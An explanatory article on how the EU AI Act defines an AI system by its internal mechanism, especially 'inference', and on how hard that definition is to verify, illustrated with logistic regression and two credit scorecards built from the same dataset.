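# Regulatory definitions that depend on how an AI system works internally, and whether they can be verified

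## Laws that depend on how a system works

A statute that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) needs to define which software it covers. Some definitions describe a program by its uses or by the harm it does. Others depend on how the program works internally, and apply only if it "infers" its outputs, runs with some independence from people, changes itself after release, or reaches decisions without a human. A judge or an official can often see what a program did to someone, but not whether it inferred its answer or looked it up in a table that an employee typed in. The company that built the program usually holds most of the evidence about that.

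The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses both sorts of definition. The European Commission describes the Act on its overview page, *AI Act*, as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world.

### Three kinds of legal test

An *effect-based test* depends on what a system does or what people use it for. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An investigator has to identify the technique, but much of the proof comes from what happened to the people exposed to it.

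A *threshold test* depends on a measured quantity. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, unless its provider shows otherwise. The number of operations used to train a model is its *training compute*. This number depends on how the developer built the model, but an official can apply the test by counting operations, without forming a view of how the model works.

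Whether a system passes a *mechanism-based test* depends on how it works internally or how it was built, regardless of its effects. The clearest example is the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers only machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Two programs could rank the same job applicants in the same order, and harm them equally, even if only one fell under the Act.

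Real provisions mix these tests. The ban on manipulation applies only to "an AI system", so an investigator who has proved the harm still has to prove how the system works. A newer ban, on systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, instead targets an effect, and the system's internals serve as evidence for it. A provider that never intended such images still breaks the rule if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate.

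Once the Act covers a system, some duties also depend on how the system works. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check the quality of their training, validation and testing data. If they built the system without any technique that involves training a model, the duty applies only to the testing data.

### The AI Act: parties, classes and dates

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For a program that reads X-rays, the maker is the provider and the hospital that runs it is the deployer.

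The Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The second level is high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting CVs or scoring people for credit. The third level is systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places almost no requirements on the remaining systems.

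The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Neither criterion concerns how a system works internally, but the risk classes apply only to programs that meet the definition of an AI system, which does depend on how a program works.

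The timetable changed in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals give two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise them. The European standards organisations had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, European Parliament Research notes, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The dates now in force are these:

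| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definitions, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
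| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The definitions have applied since early 2025, but the heaviest duties that depend on them are still about a year or more away, so nobody can have enforced those duties yet. Even after they take effect, a high-risk system that was on the market beforehand will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

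### What a trained model is

Suppose a company wants software to sort job applications. A programmer could write the rule by hand: two points for each year of experience, five for a relevant degree, and an interview for anyone with twelve points or more. Anyone who reads the code can see the rule and ask who chose the numbers.

In machine learning the programmer leaves the numbers open. The formula might be

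score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the applicant and each w is a *weight*, also called a parameter. The programmer then supplies past applications together with the decisions that recruiters made on them. A training procedure compares the formula's scores with those decisions and adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, until the two agree as closely as they can. Experience might end up with a weight of 1.83 and the degree with 6.07. No person picked those values. The AI Act's definition of training data rests on the same picture: it is data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters".

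A large language model is the same kind of object, but much larger. Its developers fit billions of weights to text. The weights are arranged in layers, with each layer's results feeding the next, and the basis for any one output is spread across weights that nobody wrote. Engineers call running a finished model "inference". This is easy to confuse with the AI Act's *capability to infer*, which concerns how a system derives the way to generate its outputs.

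A model is also only one part of a product. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The definitions they found were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture (the fixed layout of calculations that use the parameters), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

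Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, used this distinction to defend itself when regulators accused it of violating privacy rights. It argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral model because it was technically separate from the company's database of faces. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law, so we can learn little from the case about how much the argument helped.

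### What an examiner can see

How much an outsider can learn about the recruitment program depends on the access its maker gives. With *black-box access*, the examiner can only submit invented applications and read the scores. That is often enough to study the program's effects. For example, the examiner can change only the applicant's sex and see whether the score falls. But the examiner cannot tell from the scores whether anyone trained the program, because every score would be the same if an employee had typed in 1.83 and 6.07 by hand.

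*White-box access* lets the examiner see the code, the weights and the internal activity, meaning the intermediate values that the system computes on its way to an answer. The examiner can then read the formula and follow a single application through it, but may still be unable to tell where the weights came from, because a weight does not record its origin. If there are only two weights, someone could have typed them in by hand or they could have been learned from data. Billions of weights could not realistically have been typed in, but the examiner still could not tell from them which data produced them.

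*Development records* fill that gap. They are the data, code, logs and design documents that show how a system was made. An examiner could answer the question directly from a training log that shows the weights changing from random starting values to 1.83 and 6.07. But the company under examination wrote the records, and could have left things out or tidied them up.

Under EU law, regulators' access depends on the type of system. For high-risk systems, national authorities can have full access to the documentation and data sets where they need it for their tasks. They can access the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and if testing and document checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which allows automated queries to the model, or through other technical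 means, including source code. A regulation on how to run such evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The draft would have let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as source code, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

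In an *audit*, someone examines a system against a stated standard and reports the result. Auditors may work with any of these kinds of access. An *interpretability method* explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so researchers generally need white-box access to use one. They might record the activity inside a network while it processes a sentence, then alter one part and check whether the output changes. If a small group of parts appears to produce the behaviour, they call the group a *circuit*. This is a claim about computation, so an auditor who wants to use it has to connect it to the wording of a rule.

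The Commission justifies the AI Act partly by observing that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. This opacity is a good reason to regulate, but it is also a problem for a law whose scope depends on how a system works internally.

### From a legal word to a finding

Applying a mechanism-based test requires four things: a legal word, such as "infers"; a technical property that stands for the word; evidence of that property; and a rule about who must prove it and how strong the proof must be.

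"Infers" does not name a property that engineers can measure, so somebody has to choose one to stand for it. One candidate is having weights fitted to data, which is attractive because training leaves traces. But the Digital Omnibus added an annex that sorts AI systems by technique, to specify which kinds each certifying body may assess, and it lists "symbolic AI" and expert systems. These typically run on rules and facts that people wrote down, so if they can be AI systems, fitted weights cannot be the whole meaning of "infers". Even perfect records proving that a program had no trained weights would therefore not show that it falls outside the Act.

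Once the property is specified, the evidence must be about that property, not a related one. Good performance is weak evidence that a system was trained, because a hand-written rule can also perform well. A training log is much better evidence, if it is genuine and comes from the version of the product on sale.

When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. The AI Act places that burden differently at different points. Training compute above the threshold creates a *rebuttable presumption*, which the law takes as true until the other side disproves it. To keep a model with high-impact capabilities out of the systemic-risk class, its provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the Commission rejects arguments that fall short. A provider that believes its Annex III system is not high-risk must document its assessment and register the system,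 and an authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification can examine it afresh. A company that decides its product is not an AI system has no such duty, so an authority that suspects otherwise may have to start with no documentation and only a black-box view of the product.

### Two questions for the evidence

Legal analysis, laboratory experiments, compute records and court files bear on different parts of this chain. The question for each is whether an examiner with realistic access could use it to show, to the standard the law sets, that a given system infers, acts with autonomy or has significant generality.

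The other question is whether a company can avoid the property without changing what the system does. *Definitional gaming* means changing a system's design, label or paperwork so that it falls outside a legal definition while doing the same job. The AI Act has provisions against some of this. Its definition of "real-time" facial recognition and similar identification covers "limited short delays", expressly to prevent circumvention. Otherwise, a provider could add a brief pause and call the product something else. Article 80 provides for fines on providers that misclassify a system as not high-risk to escape the requirements.

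The recruitment program's maker might also avoid the legal definition by copying the numbers 1.83 and 6.07 from the trained model into a spreadsheet, deleting the training logs and selling the result as a fixed scoring table. Every applicant would get the same score as before. Would the system still be inferring? If an authority thought so, what evidence could it show a court?

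## What the definitions of an AI system require

Whether the recruitment spreadsheet is an AI system depends on the full definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations in the Act's preamble, helps to interpret the article but creates no duties of its own. Its text is on the *Recital 12* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

The Act also required the Commission to write guidelines on the definition. The Commission released them in February 2025 but had not formally adopted them by April, according to a note by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025). The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dates from July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret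 the Act authoritatively.

### Seven elements

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little:

| Element | What satisfies it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-based system | Anything that computes, including quantum and biological computers | No software |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Producing an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
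| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | The element is optional | Nothing |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal in the code, or one that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour | Hardly anything |
| "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Rules that people alone defined; basic data processing |
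| Outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Any of these; the list is open | Hardly anything |
| Outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The mere possibility of influence | Hardly anything |

In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada (2026) applied the definition to a diagnostic tool and found that every element except inference does little to exclude systems.

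The autonomy requirement excludes little software. Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission treats this as a necessary condition in its guidelines. But it also accepts that a system is independent enough if a person types in the data and the system then produces an output by itself, as a pocket calculator does. The law firm Linklaters makes the same point in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* about Microsoft Word, which runs without continuing intervention from Microsoft. The Commission adds that the degree of independence should be "reasonable", but gives no scale for measuring it.

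It is also unclear what an examiner should assess when judging autonomy. Villalobos-Quesada asks whether the degree of autonomy belongs to the whole system or to each operation, since people may choose the data while the machine fits the weights. Autonomy also depends on how people divide the work between themselves and the machine. One employer might have a recruiter read every applicant's score from a hiring program, while another lets the same program send out the rejections. An examiner could not learn from the code how much independence the program has in practice.

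Other definitions of autonomy would give an examiner more to look for. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, cites an older one from AI research, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it perceives and learns instead of on knowledge from its designer. That definition would nearly duplicate the inference element, and Poretschkin thinks the Act's own notion is closer to plain automation. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the Act for treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that an AI agent differs in structure from other software because it runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with outside tools, and using the result to choose again. An examiner could look for such a loop in the code, but this test would miss ordinary scoring programs, which produce one answer and stop.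 Many of the Act's high-risk uses involve such programs. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that agents already satisfy every element of Article 3(1), so agents do not need a new test to come under the Act.

Adaptiveness means that a system can keep learning while in use. The definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive, so a system whose weights never change after release can still be an AI system. The elements do not all have to be present throughout a system's life, so learning only during development can be enough. However, the Commission later excludes some systems because they have a limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output", which comes close to making adaptiveness a condition after all.

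### What counts as inferring

Recital 12 uses "infer" to mean both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The Commission associates obtaining outputs mainly with using a system and deriving models mainly with building it, and it reads "infers how to" in Article 3(1) as referring to the building phase. If that is right, whether a system meets this part of the definition usually depends on how it was built, so an examiner will need development records more than access to the finished product.

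The recital names two kinds of techniques that enable inference. Machine learning approaches learn from data, while logic- and knowledge-based approaches "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". Expert systems are the classic example of a knowledge-based approach. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) describes one called MYCIN, a medical program from 1972 that used doctors' knowledge, encoded as rules, to make diagnoses from blood tests.

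But the same recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons", which seems to cover expert systems. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, says it is unclear why the guidelines include expert systems, given what they exclude, and at what point such a system would fall outside the definition. Linklaters observes that all computer programs use logic. The guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but some pages later they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

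Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, try to use the word "how" to distinguish AI systems from ordinary software. On their reading, a program is an AI system if it works out a method for reaching its outputs, and ordinary software if it only applies a method that someone gave it. For example, a program that learned from data how to decide asylum cases falls under the Act, but one that applies human-written rules does not, however complex the rules are and however much depends on them. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, is also outside the Act.

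On Hermanns and colleagues' reading, a purely logical program would count as AI if it first inferred a way of deciding asylum cases and then applied it. They doubt that any such program can exist, and the logicians they asked (not a representative sample) did not support the idea either. Their reading therefore leaves the category of logic-based techniques almost empty, which is a problem because Recital 12 names these techniques expressly and the Digital Omnibus annex lists expert systems. They allow that expert systems with a large knowledge base might be an exception. They also cite a legal scholar, Krönke, who wants the Act to cover complex rule-based systems because these can be opaque in the way that makes AI risky.

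The emphasis on construction makes it fairly clear that the recruitment spreadsheet is not basic data processing, which the Commission describes as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling "at any stage of the system lifecycle". The weights 1.83 and 6.07 came from training, so the employee who copied them into a table did not define the rule. Deleting the training logs destroys the evidence of this but doesn't change where the weights came from. The maker would do better to argue that its formula was too simple to count as AI.

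### What the guidelines exclude

The Commission says some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition. Its guidelines describe four groups of excluded systems.

The most troublesome group is systems for improving mathematical optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. In one example, machine learning approximates turbulence or the physics of clouds so that a weather forecast runs faster. In another, it predicts traffic on a satellite network to help allocate bandwidth and power. Both systems contain models that learned from data, so their exclusion from the Act depends on what those models are used for. Linklaters objects that this is a subjective assessment of purpose rather than an objective assessment of technology. An examiner who found trained weights in a product would still have to establish their purpose.

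Basic data processing is easier to recognise. It includes databases that sort and filter records, ordinary spreadsheet software, dashboards that chart a company's sales, and programs that calculate statistics from opinion polls.

Systems that use classical heuristics apply ready-made rules of thumb to find good enough solutions. The Commission's example is a chess program that combines minimax with a formula for judging positions. Minimax looks ahead through the possible moves, assuming each player will pick the best one. But minimax is a search method, and the guidelines elsewhere list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI. A company with a search program could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that its program is AI or that it isn't.

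The last group is simple prediction systems. Under paragraph 49, a machine-based system is outside the definition if a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve its performance, even if it technically uses machine learning. One example predicts a share price by always giving the historical average, and another predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Taken literally, paragraph 49 has an odd consequence. A company could train a large neural network, get results no better than an average would give, and escape the Act because its network was bad. The examples suggest that the Commission had something narrower in mind, namely programs that do little more than calculate averages. But the paragraph covers "all machine-based systems" with such performance, and as Villalobos-Quesada points out, it sets no threshold. To apply it, an examiner would have to check something like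 this:

performance of the system − performance of a simple rule ≤ m

Applying the exclusion requires a measure of performance, test cases, a simple rule for comparison and a margin, and the guidelines specify none of them. If they did, the examiner could run the comparison with black-box access alone, and the exclusion would be an effect-based test inside a mechanism-based definition.

### Whether logistic regression is in or out

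Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Like the recruitment formula, it adds up weighted facts. It then converts the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In the simplest case of regression, an analyst chooses which facts to use and the form of the equation, and a fitting procedure finds the weights. Credit scoring systems, which the Act treats as high-risk, often rely on logistic regression, as Poretschkin reports. If regression does not count as AI, many of these systems may fall outside the high-risk rules.

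The difficulty comes from paragraph 42 of the guidelines, which excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or that only a tool for computing regressions faster is.

Some evidence supports excluding regression itself. The paragraph later says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and the only models mentioned up to that point are regressions. It adds that long use may be a sign of basic data processing, which fits logistic regression well. When the Commission consulted on the definition, industry representatives had also said they doubted whether logistic regression should count as AI.

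The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, takes the opposite view. Its statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) came out when the guidelines were first released, but the sentences it disputes are still in the July text. ICCL reads paragraph 42 together with paragraph 45, which contrasts changes that improve a system's computational performance with "adjustments of their decision making models". ICCL therefore argues that a regression that helps decide who gets public benefits is covered by the definition, because it is a decision-making model. Villalobos-Quesada also thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude methods for speeding up regression, not regression itself.

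Poretschkin sets out two positions on whether simple regression counts as inference, without choosing between them. In the first, a system infers only if data shape the structure of its formula, so regression does not qualify because it only fits weights within a structure chosen in advance. In the second, fitting the weights is enough, because it already counts as deriving a model from data. Poretschkin places these cases on a five-level scale of inference, which matters for classifying real systems.

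The Commission's stated reasons do not clarify the boundary much. Recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, so a model that can infer but remains basic data processing should be impossible. ICCL calls this a contradiction. Optimisation cannot mark the boundary either, because developers train practically every machine learning model by optimising something, usually by minimising errors. Poretschkin also notes that regression models do not generally improve or accelerate optimisation methods.

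How long people have used a technique is an even worse criterion. ICCL considers it irrelevant. It would also give strange results, since medical expert systems, which the Commission counts as AI, go back to the 1970s, and Trincado Castán dates the theoretical foundations of machine learning to the 1960s and 1980s.

The case for including logistic regression seems stronger. Recital 12 mentions approaches that learn from data and sets no minimum complexity. Excluding logistic regression would also mean that the Act names credit scoring as high-risk but exempts one of the most common ways of doing it. Still, a lender that relied on paragraph 42 would have a respectable argument until the Court of Justice ruled otherwise.

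### How the wording came about

One draft of the Act mentioned logistic regression by name. The history of the definition starts with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which in 2019 defined AI systems as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Sun and colleagues trace this definition back to a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The OECD definition did not use the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning, and did not mention inference.

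The Commission's proposal of April 2021 took a more technical approach, covering software built with a technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities in the light of data), and search and optimisation methods. According to Trincado Castán, who followed the wording through each stage, this approach may have been an attempt to narrow the OECD's definition.

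This version would probably have been the easiest to verify, because an examiner could have compared the developer's techniques with the list. Some critics complained that almost any program uses the statistical or search methods on the list. Others warned that a closed list would miss future techniques and encourage developers to switch to unlisted ones. One submission suggested extending the Act to software with equivalent effects, which would have added a test based on effects to stop people from evading the one based on mechanism.

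The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, made the next changes. In July 2022 several governments still found the draft definition "too broad and ambiguous", according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. That December the Council adopted its position (Pingen 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*), which limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. According to the European Commission's notice *Council of EU*, this was meant to provide clear enough criteria for telling AI from simpler software.

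The Council's text also introduced the verb "infers". It removed the annex, but two new recitals restored much of its list of techniques, including logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Trincado Castán concludes that the Council narrowed the definition less than it appeared to. The definition would cover a machine learning system that used statistics, but not a program that merely used the same statistics.

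In June 2023, by contrast, the European Parliament dropped both the techniques and the word "infers", to match the OECD's definition and avoid tying the law to current technology. A draft opinion from its Legal Affairs Committee had recommended limiting the definition to automated learning and some optimisation techniques. Parliament's recital described learning, reasoning and modelling as key characteristics of AI, but the article left them out, so autonomy was the only element that might separate AI from ordinary software. Parliament also replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", to include goals that nobody had stated. Some commentators thought this change allowed for science-fiction scenarios.

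In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to include "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covered generative AI. The EU's negotiators agreed on almost the same wording a month later. Sun and colleagues say the influence ran in both directions, because the OECD revised its text with the coming AI Act in mind.

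The final Act leaves the techniques to Recital 12, which mentions the two broad families and no longer names logistic regression. A lender can argue that lawmakers removed it from the definition. An authority can answer that they removed all the specific methods to keep the text technology-neutral, and that logistic regression is still machine learning.

### Definitions elsewhere

The OECD's current definition relies on inference even more than the EU's does. It describes autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as properties that vary between AI systems, so inference is the main thing left to distinguish AI from other software.

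In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress combined the OECD's 2019 wording with a more detailed account of how AI systems work. Under the Act, they perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use "model inference" to formulate options. To verify that a program meets this definition, an examiner would need to find a model inside it and show that an automated process had produced that model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, adopted the same definition.

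China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, define the technology by its ability to generate content such as text, pictures, audio and video. An official can therefore apply the definition by looking at a system's output, without investigating how the system works internally. But the definition is broad. It also includes "relevant technologies", and Trincado Castán asks whether a spreadsheet that draws charts from data might be one of them. The measures' provisions on training and labelling data suggest that the drafters meant machine learning.

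### Whether to define AI by mechanism at all

According to Poretschkin's summary, Jonas Schuett argued in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) that regulation should not depend on a definition of AI, because most existing definitions do not meet the requirements for legal ones. Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley similarly argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that laws should regulate behaviour instead of things wherever possible. During the consultation on the AI Act, several groups argued that the law should focus on uses, because ordinary software can harm people in the same ways as AI. Some proposed calling it a "Software Act". ICCL, by contrast, accepts the mechanism-based definition but objects to how the Commission reads it.

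Supporters of a narrow definition usually reply that a law needs some boundary between AI and ordinary software. If every program counted, many small companies would have to check their products against rules written for other problems. Estimates of compliance costs range from about €5,000 to €400,000, although Trincado Castán notes that their precision is controversial. Supporters also argue that machine learning brings problems, such as opacity and unpredictable behaviour, that justify specific rules. Critics answer that a knowledge-based program's ability to explain itself well can make it dangerous, because users may follow bad advice if the explanation sounds plausible.

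Sun and colleagues describe a compromise by Tomić and Štimac, who find Article 3(1) too conceptual to apply in practice. They would supplement it with a check for three features that any AI system should have: a decision model, data and an interface. An examiner could probably check for these easily, but much ordinary business software seems to have all three.

A more practical defence of Article 3(1) is that its vagueness does little harm. As the European Commission points out, the Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems, because its requirements depend on what a system is used for. Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and expects that the technology behind heavily regulated uses will often be sophisticated enough to clearly count as AI. That is surely right for a system that conducts job interviews with a large language model, but it is much less convincing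 for credit scoring, where a short formula can decide whether someone gets a loan.

In *What are AI systems?*, Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) base their criticism on cases like this, including COMPAS, a tool that assesses how likely an offender is to reoffend. They argue that technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes, and that excluding it encourages companies to choose or present their technology in ways that avoid the law. Companies are most tempted to do this when a rule-based system contains the results of statistics or machine learning, as the recruitment spreadsheet does.

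Meinel and colleagues would look for "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. This criterion is closer to the reason for regulating AI, since a system that people cannot fully control may need extra safeguards regardless of how it works internally. But a regulator would first have to decide who should be able to control the system and how much control is enough. For example, the recruitment program's maker can change any number in its spreadsheet, but a rejected applicant cannot.

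## Classifying real systems: credit scorecards and a diagnostic tool

Researchers have applied the definition in detail to credit scorecards and to an online questionnaire about rheumatic diseases, both of which use logistic regression. In both cases they knew how the system was developed, which an outside examiner usually would not know.

### Levels of inference

Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven, of a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, grade systems on a scale instead of asking only whether they infer. The grade depends on how much of the process that turns inputs into outputs comes from data and how much people fixed in advance.

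| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people fixed the whole calculation | Hand-written rules, simple averages |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | Regression with automatic selection of variables from a list |
| 3a | The rules themselves, in a form people can read | Decision trees |
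| 3b | The rules themselves, but only implicitly | Methods that compare a new case with similar past cases |
| 4 | The features that the rules work with, as well as the rules | Deep neural networks, large language models |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain amount. An algorithm builds the tree by looking for the questions that best separate past cases. People may limit the size of the tree, but they don't write the questions. In Level 2 regression, people at least choose the list of variables.

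Poretschkin and Naeven are sure that Level 0 is not AI under the Act and that Levels 3 and 4 have the capability to infer. They leave Levels 1 and 2 open because the guidelines' disputed paragraph on regression can be read in more than one way. The scale covers only systems that learn from data, so it doesn't help with expert systems.

The borders between levels are not sharp either. Suppose an algorithm has to divide the range from 0 to 100 into bins and may cut only at whole numbers. If it makes one cut, it has 99 options, few enough that someone could have listed them by hand, so the system is at Level 2. If it makes ten cuts, it has more than 15 trillion options, and the algorithm effectively constructs the bins from the data, as at Level 3a. Poretschkin and Naeven do not say how many options move a system from Level 2 to Level 3a. They mention a more exact measure from learning theory,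 the VC dimension, which describes the size of the space of functions a method can choose from. They left it out because it can be hard to calculate.

### Two scorecards from one dataset

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several facts, and the total indicates how risky the loan is. Poretschkin and Naeven built two from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The dataset records ten facts about each borrower and whether that person later defaulted, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on a payment. Poretschkin and Naeven dropped age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, built the scorecards on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest.

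Building a scorecard starts with *binning*, which means dividing each variable into ranges, such as income bands. Each bin then gets a number called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all non-defaulters in the bin / share of all defaulters in the bin)

For example, one trial bin held borrowers with monthly incomes up to 2,692. It contained about 13.1% of the non-defaulters and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence was ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30. A logistic regression then determines how much each variable counts, and the results are converted into points. On these scorecards, 20 extra points double the odds that a borrower will not default.

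For one scorecard, a decision tree algorithm set the bin boundaries within limits the researchers chose, and another automatic procedure selected the variables. Every bin had to hold at least 5% of the borrowers, and, with a few exceptions, the risk had to move in one direction from bin to bin. For the other scorecard, the researchers studied tables of default rates and set the boundaries themselves. They discarded any variable they could not divide into bins that met the limits and made intuitive sense.

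| | Tree-binned scorecard | Hand-binned scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what set the bins | Decision tree algorithm | Researchers |
| Who or what selected the variables | Automatic procedure | Researchers |
| Final model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| Points for no past payment 30–59 days late | 8 | 8 |
| Points for one | −13 | −14 |
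| Points for two or more | −28 | −29 |
| Level of inference | 3a | 1 |

AUROC is the chance that a scorecard ranks a randomly chosen non-defaulter as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The scorecards are almost equally good by this measure. The gap is larger in average precision, which is more informative when defaults are rare, and fewer than 7% of borrowers here defaulted.

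The two scorecards share five of their six variables, and both use logistic regression to set the weights, but they are two levels apart. If the legal threshold lies anywhere between Level 1 and Level 3a, one lender has a high-risk AI system and the other has ordinary software, even though one late payment would lower a borrower's score by 13 points on one scorecard and 14 on the other.

This result depends on Poretschkin and Naeven's own rule that the component with the highest level determines the level of the whole system. The Act contains no such rule, but classifying each component separately would give odd results. The binning algorithm makes no predictions, so it is not an AI system by itself. An examiner who looked only at the final regression would put both scorecards at Level 1 and miss the tree's contribution. The researchers therefore insist on examining the whole workflow.

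An examiner who had only the finished scorecards could learn little about that workflow. The tree and the researchers produced identical bins for all three variables that count late payments. Their income bins differ, with boundaries at 3,332.50 and 3,920.50 from the tree and at 3,000 and 5,000 from the researchers. The round numbers hint that a person chose them, but someone could also have rounded an algorithm's boundaries. To establish whether a person or an algorithm chose the bins, the examiner would need development records, such as the binning code and earlier versions of the scorecard.

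### When a person overrules the tree

Two of the tree's income bins earn the same number of points, and an analyst would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven say that this leaves the scorecard at Level 3a, because the structure still comes from the data. Replacing the tree's boundaries with new ones set by the analyst, however, "destroys the capability to infer" that the tree had added. Because their rule classifies a system by its highest-level component, the whole scorecard would drop to Level 1 only if the analyst did this for every variable with tree-made bins and also selected the variables by hand.

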